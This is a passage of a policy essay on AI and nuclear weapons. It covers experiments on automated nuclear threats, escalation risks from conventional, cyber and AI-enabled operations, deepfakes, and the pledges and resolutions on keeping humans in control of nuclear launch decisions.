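In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more effective in this way. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other AI launches automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that the order is real.

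The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment three times. They recruited 800 members of the UK public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024, and each person read one version. For the second survey they removed a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of the UK Parliament (MPs) using the same wording as the second survey. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions in random order.

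The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | Higher, but not significant | About 9 points higher |
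| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. But 42% to 47% of respondents supported defying Putin, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened, favour more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more. It had no significant effect on any of these, possibly because opinions were already so strong that they could hardly become stronger.

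The researchers call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent", and the MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. Automation was expected to work by making the threat more believable, but the MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that backing down from an unprecedented threat would be easier to justify to voters. The result could also be due to chance. Its p-value was about 0.02, and if automation affected none of the three outcomes, three independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 6% of the time.

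Everyone in the first survey began with a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% after that warning to 45% after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. Making the threat explicit seems to have mattered at least as much as automating it.

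### Bluffing about automation

The scenario told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system existed. A real government would have to find out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no state is likely to share the source code of such a system, because an enemy could look for weaknesses in it. A demonstration would help, but it would show only that the system can work, not that it is switched on. Even the Soviet test of 1984 looked unremarkable to the foreign intelligence service that tracked it.

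Leaders also have a strong reason to lie about having automated a threat. Suppose that a human-controlled threat keeps NATO out of Estonia 50% of the time and an automated one 59% of the time, in line with the nine-point difference among MPs. If the human-controlled threat fails, Putin can still decide not to launch. If the automated one fails, which happens 41% of the time, the system starts a nuclear war unless it malfunctions. A successful bluff would deter NATO as often as a real automated threat, without that risk. A leader could also build a real system and keep a secret way to switch it off, though the off switch might not work when needed.

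Opponents can make the same calculation, so they should doubt most claims of automation. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war, did not trust his own army, or had publicly staked his reputation on it. Spies and intercepted messages might reveal whether the claim was true. A government caught bluffing would find it harder to make its next threat work, and the next opponent might dismiss a true warning.

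Schwartz and Horowitz recommend discouraging automation by agreeing on a ban, threatening sanctions against states that build such systems, and strengthening second-strike forces. A state that trusts its second strike has less need for a dead hand. A target's second strike can also deter a leader from switching on an automated threat, but it has no effect on the computer once the threat is active. NATO governments would then have to decide whether to defy the threat, and Schwartz and Horowitz want them to rehearse that decision in wargames.

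### When both sides automate

In a game of chicken, the advantage goes to the driver who throws out the steering wheel first, provided that the other driver sees it. If both do it at once, they crash. Two governments in a crisis would each have a reason to commit first by automating its threats, and since neither can see the other's software, each might do so without knowing that the other already had. Their red lines might also conflict. One side's system might launch if the other's aircraft took off, while the other's might launch if those aircraft were prevented from defending an ally.

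Automation on both sides also makes each side's errors more dangerous. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis. The chance that at least one does so is about 2%, and the other would then retaliate automatically. People in control of the second side's weapons might recognise a single missile as an accident, or at least wait for an explanation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off share values within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear exchange could not be undone.

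The danger posed by two automated systems depends mostly on what triggers them. They could remain inactive throughout a conventional war if both wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory and a loss of contact with their leaders. But if both launch when sensors detect conventional missiles or strike aircraft, as in the Estonia scenario, the first air raid could start a nuclear war before either government had discussed it.

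## How conventional and cyber operations could lead to nuclear use

Conventional attacks can lead to nuclear use even when people control every nuclear launch, because leaders may mistake such attacks for the start of a nuclear war. Armed forces are adopting AI faster for conventional warfare than for nuclear command, using it to find targets, guide drones and plan air raids. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons does not cover these uses.

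### Entanglement and inadvertent escalation

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, networks, bases or weapons between nuclear and conventional forces. The best-known work on it, *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that conventional weapons increasingly threaten command and warning systems on which nuclear forces also depend. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for SIPRI, gives several examples. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander system fires missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, so a country under attack may not know which kind is coming until it lands.

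A Carnegie Endowment report uses "entanglement" more broadly, to include conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command. A conventional missile aimed at a nuclear silo would count in that sense. Under the narrower definition it would only be a counterforce weapon, because the missile and the silo share nothing.

Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent was not intended. Suppose a commander bombs a radar so that his aircraft can get past it. He doesn't know that the radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles, and the country that owns it puts its nuclear forces on alert. The escalation would have been deliberate if he had bombed the radar to frighten that country, and accidental if a crew had fired without orders. AI can make the line between inadvertent and accidental escalation less clear. If software mislabels the radar as a supply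 depot and an officer approves the strike, the attack is deliberate, but nobody meant to hit a radar. SIPRI classes escalation from mistaken actions as accidental, which seems right here.

The worry that conventional or cyber operations could lead to nuclear use predates modern AI. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) among the most important works on the subject. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives four reasons why the risk is growing: conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons are improving; nuclear command relies more on shared equipment; cost-cutting has left the American system with fewer backups; and American, Russian and Chinese planners all envisage attacking an opponent's command systems in a conventional war. None of these reasons depends on AI, but AI could make attacks on command systems easier to plan and carry out.

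### An air campaign that looks like a first strike

Suppose two nuclear states are fighting a conventional war. The attacker's targeting software searches satellite images, radio signals and intelligence reports, then ranks sites by how much their loss would weaken the defender's conventional forces. Four sites near the top of the list also serve the defender's nuclear forces.

| Site | Why the attacker wants to hit it | What the nuclear forces lose |
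|---|---|---|
| Long-range radar | It tracks conventional missiles | Confirmation of a nuclear attack |
| Ground station for early-warning satellites | The satellites detect launches of conventional glide weapons | The first warning of a nuclear attack |
| Command post | It directs conventional missile units | A route for launch orders |
| Satellite communications station | It connects air bases | Contact with bombers and mobile launchers |

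The second row follows one of Acton's examples. If the United States deploys long-range conventional glide weapons, Russian warning satellites will become useful for detecting them, and Washington will have a new reason to attack those satellites. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes the reverse case, in which Russia attacks American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through European defences, and Americans think Russia is preparing for nuclear war.

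Faster planning with AI lets the attacker hit all four sites in one night instead of over two weeks. The defender's software can probably determine what hit each site, but not why. SIPRI points out that AI may be good at predicting where a missile will land but poor at inferring intentions.

Suppose that before the attacks, the defender's officers put the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 3%. They think an opponent preparing one would destroy all four sites in a night 90% of the time, and an opponent fighting a conventional war would do so only 5% of the time. Once all four sites are destroyed in a night, their estimate rises to about 36%. But if AI has made conventional campaigns so fast that 60% of them would destroy all four sites in a night, the correct estimate is only about 4%. The defender overestimates the danger because it doesn't know how much the attacker's conventional methods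 have changed.

Whether that error matters depends on the forces on both sides. In the earlier model, leaders had reason to strike first above a 30% chance of attack if their counterforce was good, and above 90% if most of the opponent's weapons would survive. The mistaken estimate of 36% would therefore give them reason to strike first only if their counterforce was good, while the correct estimate would not give them reason to in either case.

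*Escalation through Entanglement* calls this kind of error "misinterpreted warning" and identifies two other pressures. One is crisis instability, in which the defender may correctly guess that the raid was conventional but fear that it will soon be unable to send launch orders. The other is the "damage-limitation window". A state may plan to limit the damage of a nuclear war by shooting down missiles or destroying them before launch. If it is losing the sensors it needs for this, it has a reason to escalate while the plan can still work, even if it doesn't think a nuclear attack is imminent.

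The defender would still be unlikely to respond with a nuclear launch. It would more probably put its forces on alert or move its launchers out of their bases, though this could alarm the attacker. A defender that relies on launch on warning would be in the worst position, because it would be losing the sensors that provide the warning. Acton thinks China may be considering launch on warning, though more probably for crises than for everyday use. States that store warheads apart from their launchers need longer to fire, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

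### Attacks that did not lead to nuclear use

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to put more emphasis on attacks from the air, including by drones. It did not use nuclear weapons, even after Ukraine hit more bomber bases in 2025.

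This is good evidence that an attack on nuclear-related systems need not lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia might interpret similar damage by American missiles very differently.

During its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani research institute, report that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. The short warning probably had more to do with the missile's speed and the short distance than with AI. Su and colleagues think the short warning gives Pakistan a significant incentive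 to use AI to speed up its nuclear response. However, faster software could not have determined whether the warhead was nuclear either. Waiting for the impact was the only reliable way to find out, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

### Separating nuclear and conventional systems

States could reduce the danger by sharing fewer command systems between conventional and nuclear forces. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability* summarises a 2025 thesis in which Connor Bergin, an American Air Force captain, recommends command systems that serve only conventional forces. An opponent could then attack those systems without cutting nuclear forces off from command.

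Separate networks for nuclear and conventional forces cost more than shared ones, and sharing can protect a system if an opponent spares it for fear of a nuclear response. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States tried to encourage that fear by threatening that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks opponents may dismiss it as bluster.

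His simplest proposal is to make officers more aware of the problem, so that they don't plan such attacks carelessly or assume the worst when they suffer one. Targeting software could help if planners marked the sites that probably serve nuclear forces and required a senior officer's approval to attack them. This would work only where intelligence had identified those sites. The defender might have to reveal some of them to protect them, which would also show an opponent planning a real first strike where to aim.

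### Whether faster fighting leaves less time

AI can shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it, which may leave leaders less time to negotiate between attacks. Sethi contrasts this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

Expecting a fast war could be dangerous even in peacetime. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that states may fear losing a conventional war before their leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond by adopting launch on warning or by giving commanders advance authority to launch. Hurried leaders are also more likely to rely on intuition.

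But faster planning does not speed up the rest of an attack. Suppose a staff needs an hour to choose a target and an aircraft needs two hours to reach it. If AI cuts the planning to one minute, the attack still takes about two hours. An army that has run out of missiles cannot fight faster even if its software finds more targets. AI matters most when weapons are plentiful and already close to their targets, as with drones circling over a battlefield.

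AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI-enabled hypersonic glide weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. These weapons fly no faster than ballistic missiles, but they can come much closer before radar detects them. Acton thinks warning satellites would probably detect the launch, so a state with working satellites should lose much less time. A state whose satellites were knocked out early in a conventional war could lose most of its decision time. The main danger may therefore come from glide weapons combined with earlier attacks on shared satellites.

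Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the worst predictions. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. States with small arsenals have less reason to trust theirs, so this is less reassuring in their case.

### The flash-war analogy

A "flash war" is a conflict that automatic systems escalate before people can intervene. The name comes from the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions flash wars among the risks that other writers expect from military AI.

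American regulators traced the crash partly to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. Other programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Each program followed its instructions, but together they helped drive the price down.

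Military systems could interact in a similar way. Suppose one side's drones advance whenever the other side switches on a radar, and the other side's software switches on more radars whenever drones approach. Each step triggers the next, though neither government has decided to escalate. Neither side can test beforehand how the two systems interact, because neither will share its software. AI Frontiers expects opposing military AI systems to first meet in a real confrontation.

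The analogy with financial markets exaggerates how fast most wars could escalate. Electronic trades take a fraction of a second, while ships and aircraft need minutes or hours to move and eventually run out of fuel and ammunition. Launching nuclear weapons also requires a human order, unless a state has automated the launch. Cyber operations come closest to the speed of financial markets, because software on both sides can act almost instantly.

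In another way the analogy is too optimistic. In 2010 the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. No neutral authority can pause a war or undo a missile strike. Each side can build pauses into its own systems, for example by requiring approval before drones cross a certain line, but it may be reluctant to if it thinks the opponent will keep firing.

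*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a conventional conflict. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. The study concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. This early evidence comes from a single exploratory game, which can illustrate how escalation might happen but not how often.

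### Spying, disruption and sabotage

A cyber operation can steal information, disrupt a conventional network or corrupt NC3. Theft leaves the network working, but a stolen schedule of missile patrols could help an attacker find the launchers. Theft can also calm a crisis if the stolen messages show that the opponent is not preparing to attack. Disrupting a conventional network is dangerous when nuclear forces also use it. Corrupting NC3 could produce a false warning, block a genuine order or make leaders doubt whether their orders will get through.

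The victim may not know whether it faces espionage or sabotage, because an intruder needs much the same access to copy a file as to alter or delete it. In peacetime, engineers who find hostile code on a nuclear network can remove it and investigate, but in a war they might have only hours to tell leaders whether the system still works.

The victim of a cyber operation may also blame the wrong country. Su and colleagues cite Chinese and American experts who worry that a third party might use a cyber operation to provoke a conflict. They also suggest that American allies such as Japan may develop ways to disrupt an opponent's nuclear command if they lose confidence in American protection. If Japan disabled a Chinese radar, China might suspect that the United States had ordered it.

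### What hacking tests can show

AI systems can help an attacker find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test this ability, sometimes on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Taking over a cyber range requires skill, but it does not show that a system could break into an isolated nuclear network.

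A cyber range normally contains at least one route to the goal, because a test that nobody could pass would reveal little, but a real network may have none. Ranges also tend to use common software, which AI systems have learned about in training, while nuclear command includes old and specially built equipment that few outsiders have seen. If the network has no connection to the internet, someone has to carry the attack code inside or hide it in a component. The code must then work at the right moment, even though the attacker could never test it on the real system.

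Isolated systems can still be attacked, however. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes the allegation that the United States and Israel were responsible, and lists such operations among the reasons for concern about new technology. But whoever made Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get the code inside. AI could speed up the programming much more easily than it could recruit a technician to provide that access.

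An attacker could cut some of the links on which nuclear command relies without entering the isolated network, by disabling a commercial satellite operator or a conventional military network. Test ranges resemble these outside networks much more closely than they resemble the isolated one, so success on a test range is better evidence that an attacker could disable the outside networks.

Defenders can use the same AI skills to find weaknesses first, helped by full access to their own code. They can also use AI to monitor networks for unusual activity. Acton thought it possible that cyber technology would come to favour defence more than it does now, which would make shared command systems safer. However, engineers must test every repair to a nuclear system in case it blocks a genuine order, so a weakness that AI finds in an hour could take months to fix.

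Sethi proposes an air gap, or physical separation, between the launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. This would make it harder for hostile code to spread from a warning computer to the launch system, but it would not protect a president from false information on the warning computer.

### False images and real messages

Someone may be able to mislead a government without hacking anything. Sethi warns that an AI-generated video of a leader making a nuclear threat could worsen a crisis. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Even a crude fake can mislead a government. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

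A fake video would probably not cause a nuclear launch by itself, because governments can check it against satellite images, intelligence and direct contacts. It could do more harm by prompting a government to move its forces or put them on alert before it has finished checking. Suppose a fake shows a president ordering nuclear forces to prepare for war. A rival government needs three hours to establish that the video is fake, but starts moving its missile launchers after one hour. The president's satellites detect the movement, and he puts his forces on alert. By the time experts expose the fake, each government has real evidence that the other is preparing its nuclear forces.

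Fakes also make it easier to doubt true messages. If a leader broadcasts a sincere offer to stop fighting, the other side might dismiss it as a trick. Secure lines between governments help because each side can ask whether the other really sent a message. Sethi therefore wants states to prohibit cyberattacks on crisis communications as well as on NC3. An army that cuts its opponent's communications to win a conventional battle could also cut the line its own government needs to deny a fake.

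## What states have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

At least five of the nine nuclear states have said that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of their promises apply only to the launch decision, while others also cover the information that leads to it. None of the promises is a treaty, and outsiders cannot check whether governments are keeping them.

### The American, British and French formula

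In October 2022 the Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out an administration's nuclear policy. The review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decisions on nuclear use. General Cotton repeated the promise to the Senate in 2025, so it outlasted the change of president. But it is executive policy, and a President can replace it without asking Congress.

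Britain had promised in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. A month later Britain, France and the United States put the longer wording into a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The paper commits them politically but not legally.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision. The provision sets no penalty and bans no particular system. It covers the execution of a decision more clearly than the information on which the decision is based. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others had proposed a stricter bill, which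 would have banned spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it.

### What China and the United States have agreed

China joined the United States in a narrower promise on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point. The two governments published separate accounts of the conversation, not a signed agreement. The wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice that lead to it.

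Talks resumed slowly under Donald Trump. He and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own account, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), with another exchange due by November and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing's account included the principle that AI must remain under human control. Because neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with enforcement or verification, the article classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals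 communicate.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These are different promises, since a strike on a single radar is a military decision but perhaps not a major operation. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who switches on targeting software in the morning is, in a sense, involved in every strike it carries out that day. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so its scope depends on Bessent's account.

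### The United Nations resolution

Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on the subject, the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over their NC3 systems, whether or not these contain AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even when they use the word "demands".

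The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists six nuclear-armed states among the opponents (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. China is not among the listed opponents, so it must have abstained, a year after it affirmed human control with Biden.

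Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quoted their own pledge, so opposing it did not necessarily mean opposing human control. The resolution differs from their pledge in ways that may have mattered to them. It covers whole command systems instead of just the actions critical to a decision, asks governments to explain their safeguards, and describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use.

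The best-documented American objection is to a different resolution, on military AI in general. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said this resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare considers the American vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that outlook, which is plausible but is an inference about motive.

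Governments that did not oppose the resolution raised more specific problems, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted for it but thought it confused general digital risks, such as intrusion, with those particular to AI, and gave too little detail about next steps. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back".

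States have promised little more since. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, so it produced no agreed commitment on AI, according to the Jiji Press report *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). At the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, India said humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for keeping those weapons under human control, but no nuclear power attended the meeting, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

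### Whether Russia has made a pledge

Researchers disagree about whether Russia has made such a promise. In a paper for CSIS and Scale AI, Jensen and colleagues list it among seven states with some commitment to human control, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that it has made no such pledge.

The difference probably depends on what counts as a commitment. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President. Under a broad definition, that could count as a commitment to human control. But the doctrine specifies who has the authority without limiting what software may do. A President could use that authority to switch on an automatic system in advance, much as a Soviet leader could have activated Perimeter.

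Schwartz and Horowitz are therefore right in the sense that Russia has made no pledge comparable to the American, British, French or Chinese ones. Its vote against resolution 80/23 doesn't prove this, because three of the states that had made pledges also voted against it. The declaration that Vladimir Putin issued with Trump and Xi in November 2026 doesn't contain such a pledge. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the old vow that nuclear war must never be fought. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

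### What the promises leave open

The differences in wording matter most when a person takes part but software does much of the work. The table applies three of the texts to four such cases. Its judgements are interpretations of the wording, since no state has published its own answers.

| Case | Biden–Xi: "the decision to use" | US, Britain and France: "informing and executing" | Resolution 80/23: command systems |
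|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone concludes that an attack is under way, and a president then orders a launch | Allowed | Breach, if the conclusion counts as a critical action | Breach |
| Software drafts the strike options, and an officer approves the list without reading it | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| A leader switches on a system that will launch by itself after nuclear explosions | Unclear, because the leader decided in advance | Breach | Breach |
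| Targeting software in a conventional war selects a radar that also gives nuclear warning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The American, British and French formula is the strongest of the national pledges, but its strength depends on what counts as "critical". Choosing which warheads to aim at which missile bases after a president has ordered a strike seems critical to executing the decision. Translating an intercepted message that changes a president's mind might be just as critical, although nobody would know until afterwards. Su and colleagues observe that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions must remain under human oversight.

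States also disagree about what counts as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision-making, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. If both countries promised to keep AI out of NC3, the promise would cover American early-warning satellites but might not cover Chinese ones.

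A promise that mentions only AI would also let a state keep a fixed-rule system like Perimeter, since the state could truthfully say that no AI controlled its weapons. Resolution 80/23 avoids this problem because it covers command systems "including those that integrate" AI.

### Why inspection would be difficult

New START inspectors could count missiles because missiles are large and take a long time to build. Inspectors visiting a command post could confirm that its launch software waits for an officer's approval, but a technician could remove that requirement the next day by changing one setting, and the command post would look exactly the same.

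Inspectors could make such changes easier to detect by recording a hash of the software, a short string of characters that is calculated from the code and changes if the code is altered. On the next visit they would calculate the hash again and compare the two. But routine security repairs would also change the hash, so the inspectors would have to examine the software after every repair. They would also need to know that they had seen every relevant computer, because the automatic launch program could be on one the state had not shown them. And they could not tell from a hash whether the officer reads a recommendation before approving it.

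Secrecy is an even greater obstacle to verification. To prove that it has no automatic path from warning to launch, a state would have to show how warnings and orders travel from its sensors to its missiles. An opponent could use the same information to decide which links to cut. An inspection meant to reassure both sides could therefore weaken the inspected state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

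A promise may be worth having even if nobody can check it. A state that breaks a limit on missiles gains more missiles, but most leaders have little to gain from secretly giving up control over their own weapons. A state that fears an attack on its leaders may still want a dead hand, whatever it has promised. A pledge may do more to discourage threats like the one in the Estonia experiment, because a leader who made such a threat would have to announce it, and so break the pledge in public.

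### Measures that do not need inspection

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear weapons, warning and command systems for ways an error, a hacker or a disloyal insider could cause a launch. The United States carried out one from 1990 to 1992, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. Fail-safe reviews are the easiest measure to adopt because a state benefits from fixing what it finds even if its rivals do nothing, and it can keep the findings secret. But they do little to reassure rivals, who see at most an announcement that the review took place.

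Kimball (2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*) goes further, proposing that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices. Auditors with security clearances could keep classified details secret, but foreign governments would have to trust their findings. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These would need careful testing to make sure they didn't block genuine orders.

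Such reviews would be more systematic if reviewers used a risk-assessment framework to examine how several failures could combine, as safety engineers do for nuclear power plants. Suppose warning software falsely confirms an attack once in 50 years, officers miss the error one time in ten, and a president who receives the false report orders a launch one time in 20. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10,000 a year. If officers trust the software so much that they miss half of its errors, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000, even though the software is no worse. Nobody knows the true figures, and in a crisis the failures would not be independent. But the example shows that training officers may matter as much as improving the software.

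States could also agree on functions that AI must never perform. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the United States and China, made such proposals before the September summit. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang would bar AI from independently deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

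These rules are easier to understand than "human control", and they cover attacks on the other side's command systems as well as the launch decision. They would not remove the danger from entanglement, because a person could still order such an attack. The victim of a cyberattack couldn't tell from the damage whether a person or a program had started it, so it would need some way to ask the other side.

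The incident channel announced in September could become a hotline. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the channel would require both governments first to make companies report serious incidents at home, and then to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. Sisson said that news of anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

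An armed force may be much less willing than a company to report that its software has failed, because the report would reveal a weakness. A government could also launch a deliberate attack and then use the hotline to claim that the attack was an accident. The caller would be more believable if it could show that it had shut the system down, or if it had reported smaller incidents honestly before. The hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call.

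Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. A general definition would probably have the same problem. It would be more useful to agree on how to judge cases like those in the table, which diplomats could do using imaginary systems, without describing real ones. Su and colleagues similarly propose that nuclear states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

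### Why states refuse binding rules

American objections are largely about who would make the rules. In October 2026 the United States argued that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position is a reason to reject a world body with authority over AI, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement among a few nuclear states to ban automated launch, which the United States already says it will not use.

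The Korea Times explains that China refuses three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. That argument applies to limits on the number of weapons, but a rule that a person must authorise every launch would place the same demand on a state with 600 warheads as on one with 4,000.

Nuclear states have reason to keep their command systems secret, but resolution 80/23 allowed for this by asking them to share information "without prejudice to national security". At least one nuclear state is open to binding law on some nuclear questions. India told the disarmament committee in October that it was prepared to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, according to News India Times.

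Competition may be the most serious obstacle. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A ban on automated launch would put neither country at much of a disadvantage in that race. Rules on warning, intelligence analysis or drafting options would affect more of what a president sees before deciding, but they would also restrict software that both countries' armed forces want for conventional war.

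## Why military adoption may outpace regulation

One explanation for the lack of binding rules on military AI is that armed forces adopt it faster than governments can regulate it. This pace argument has five premises:

1. Rival states fear falling behind each other in military AI.
2. Presidents and defence ministers can order armed forces to adopt AI without new legislation.
3. Companies already sell AI models that armed forces can use.
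4. Secrecy keeps outsiders from examining how armed forces use AI.
5. Laws on civilian AI take years to write and apply.

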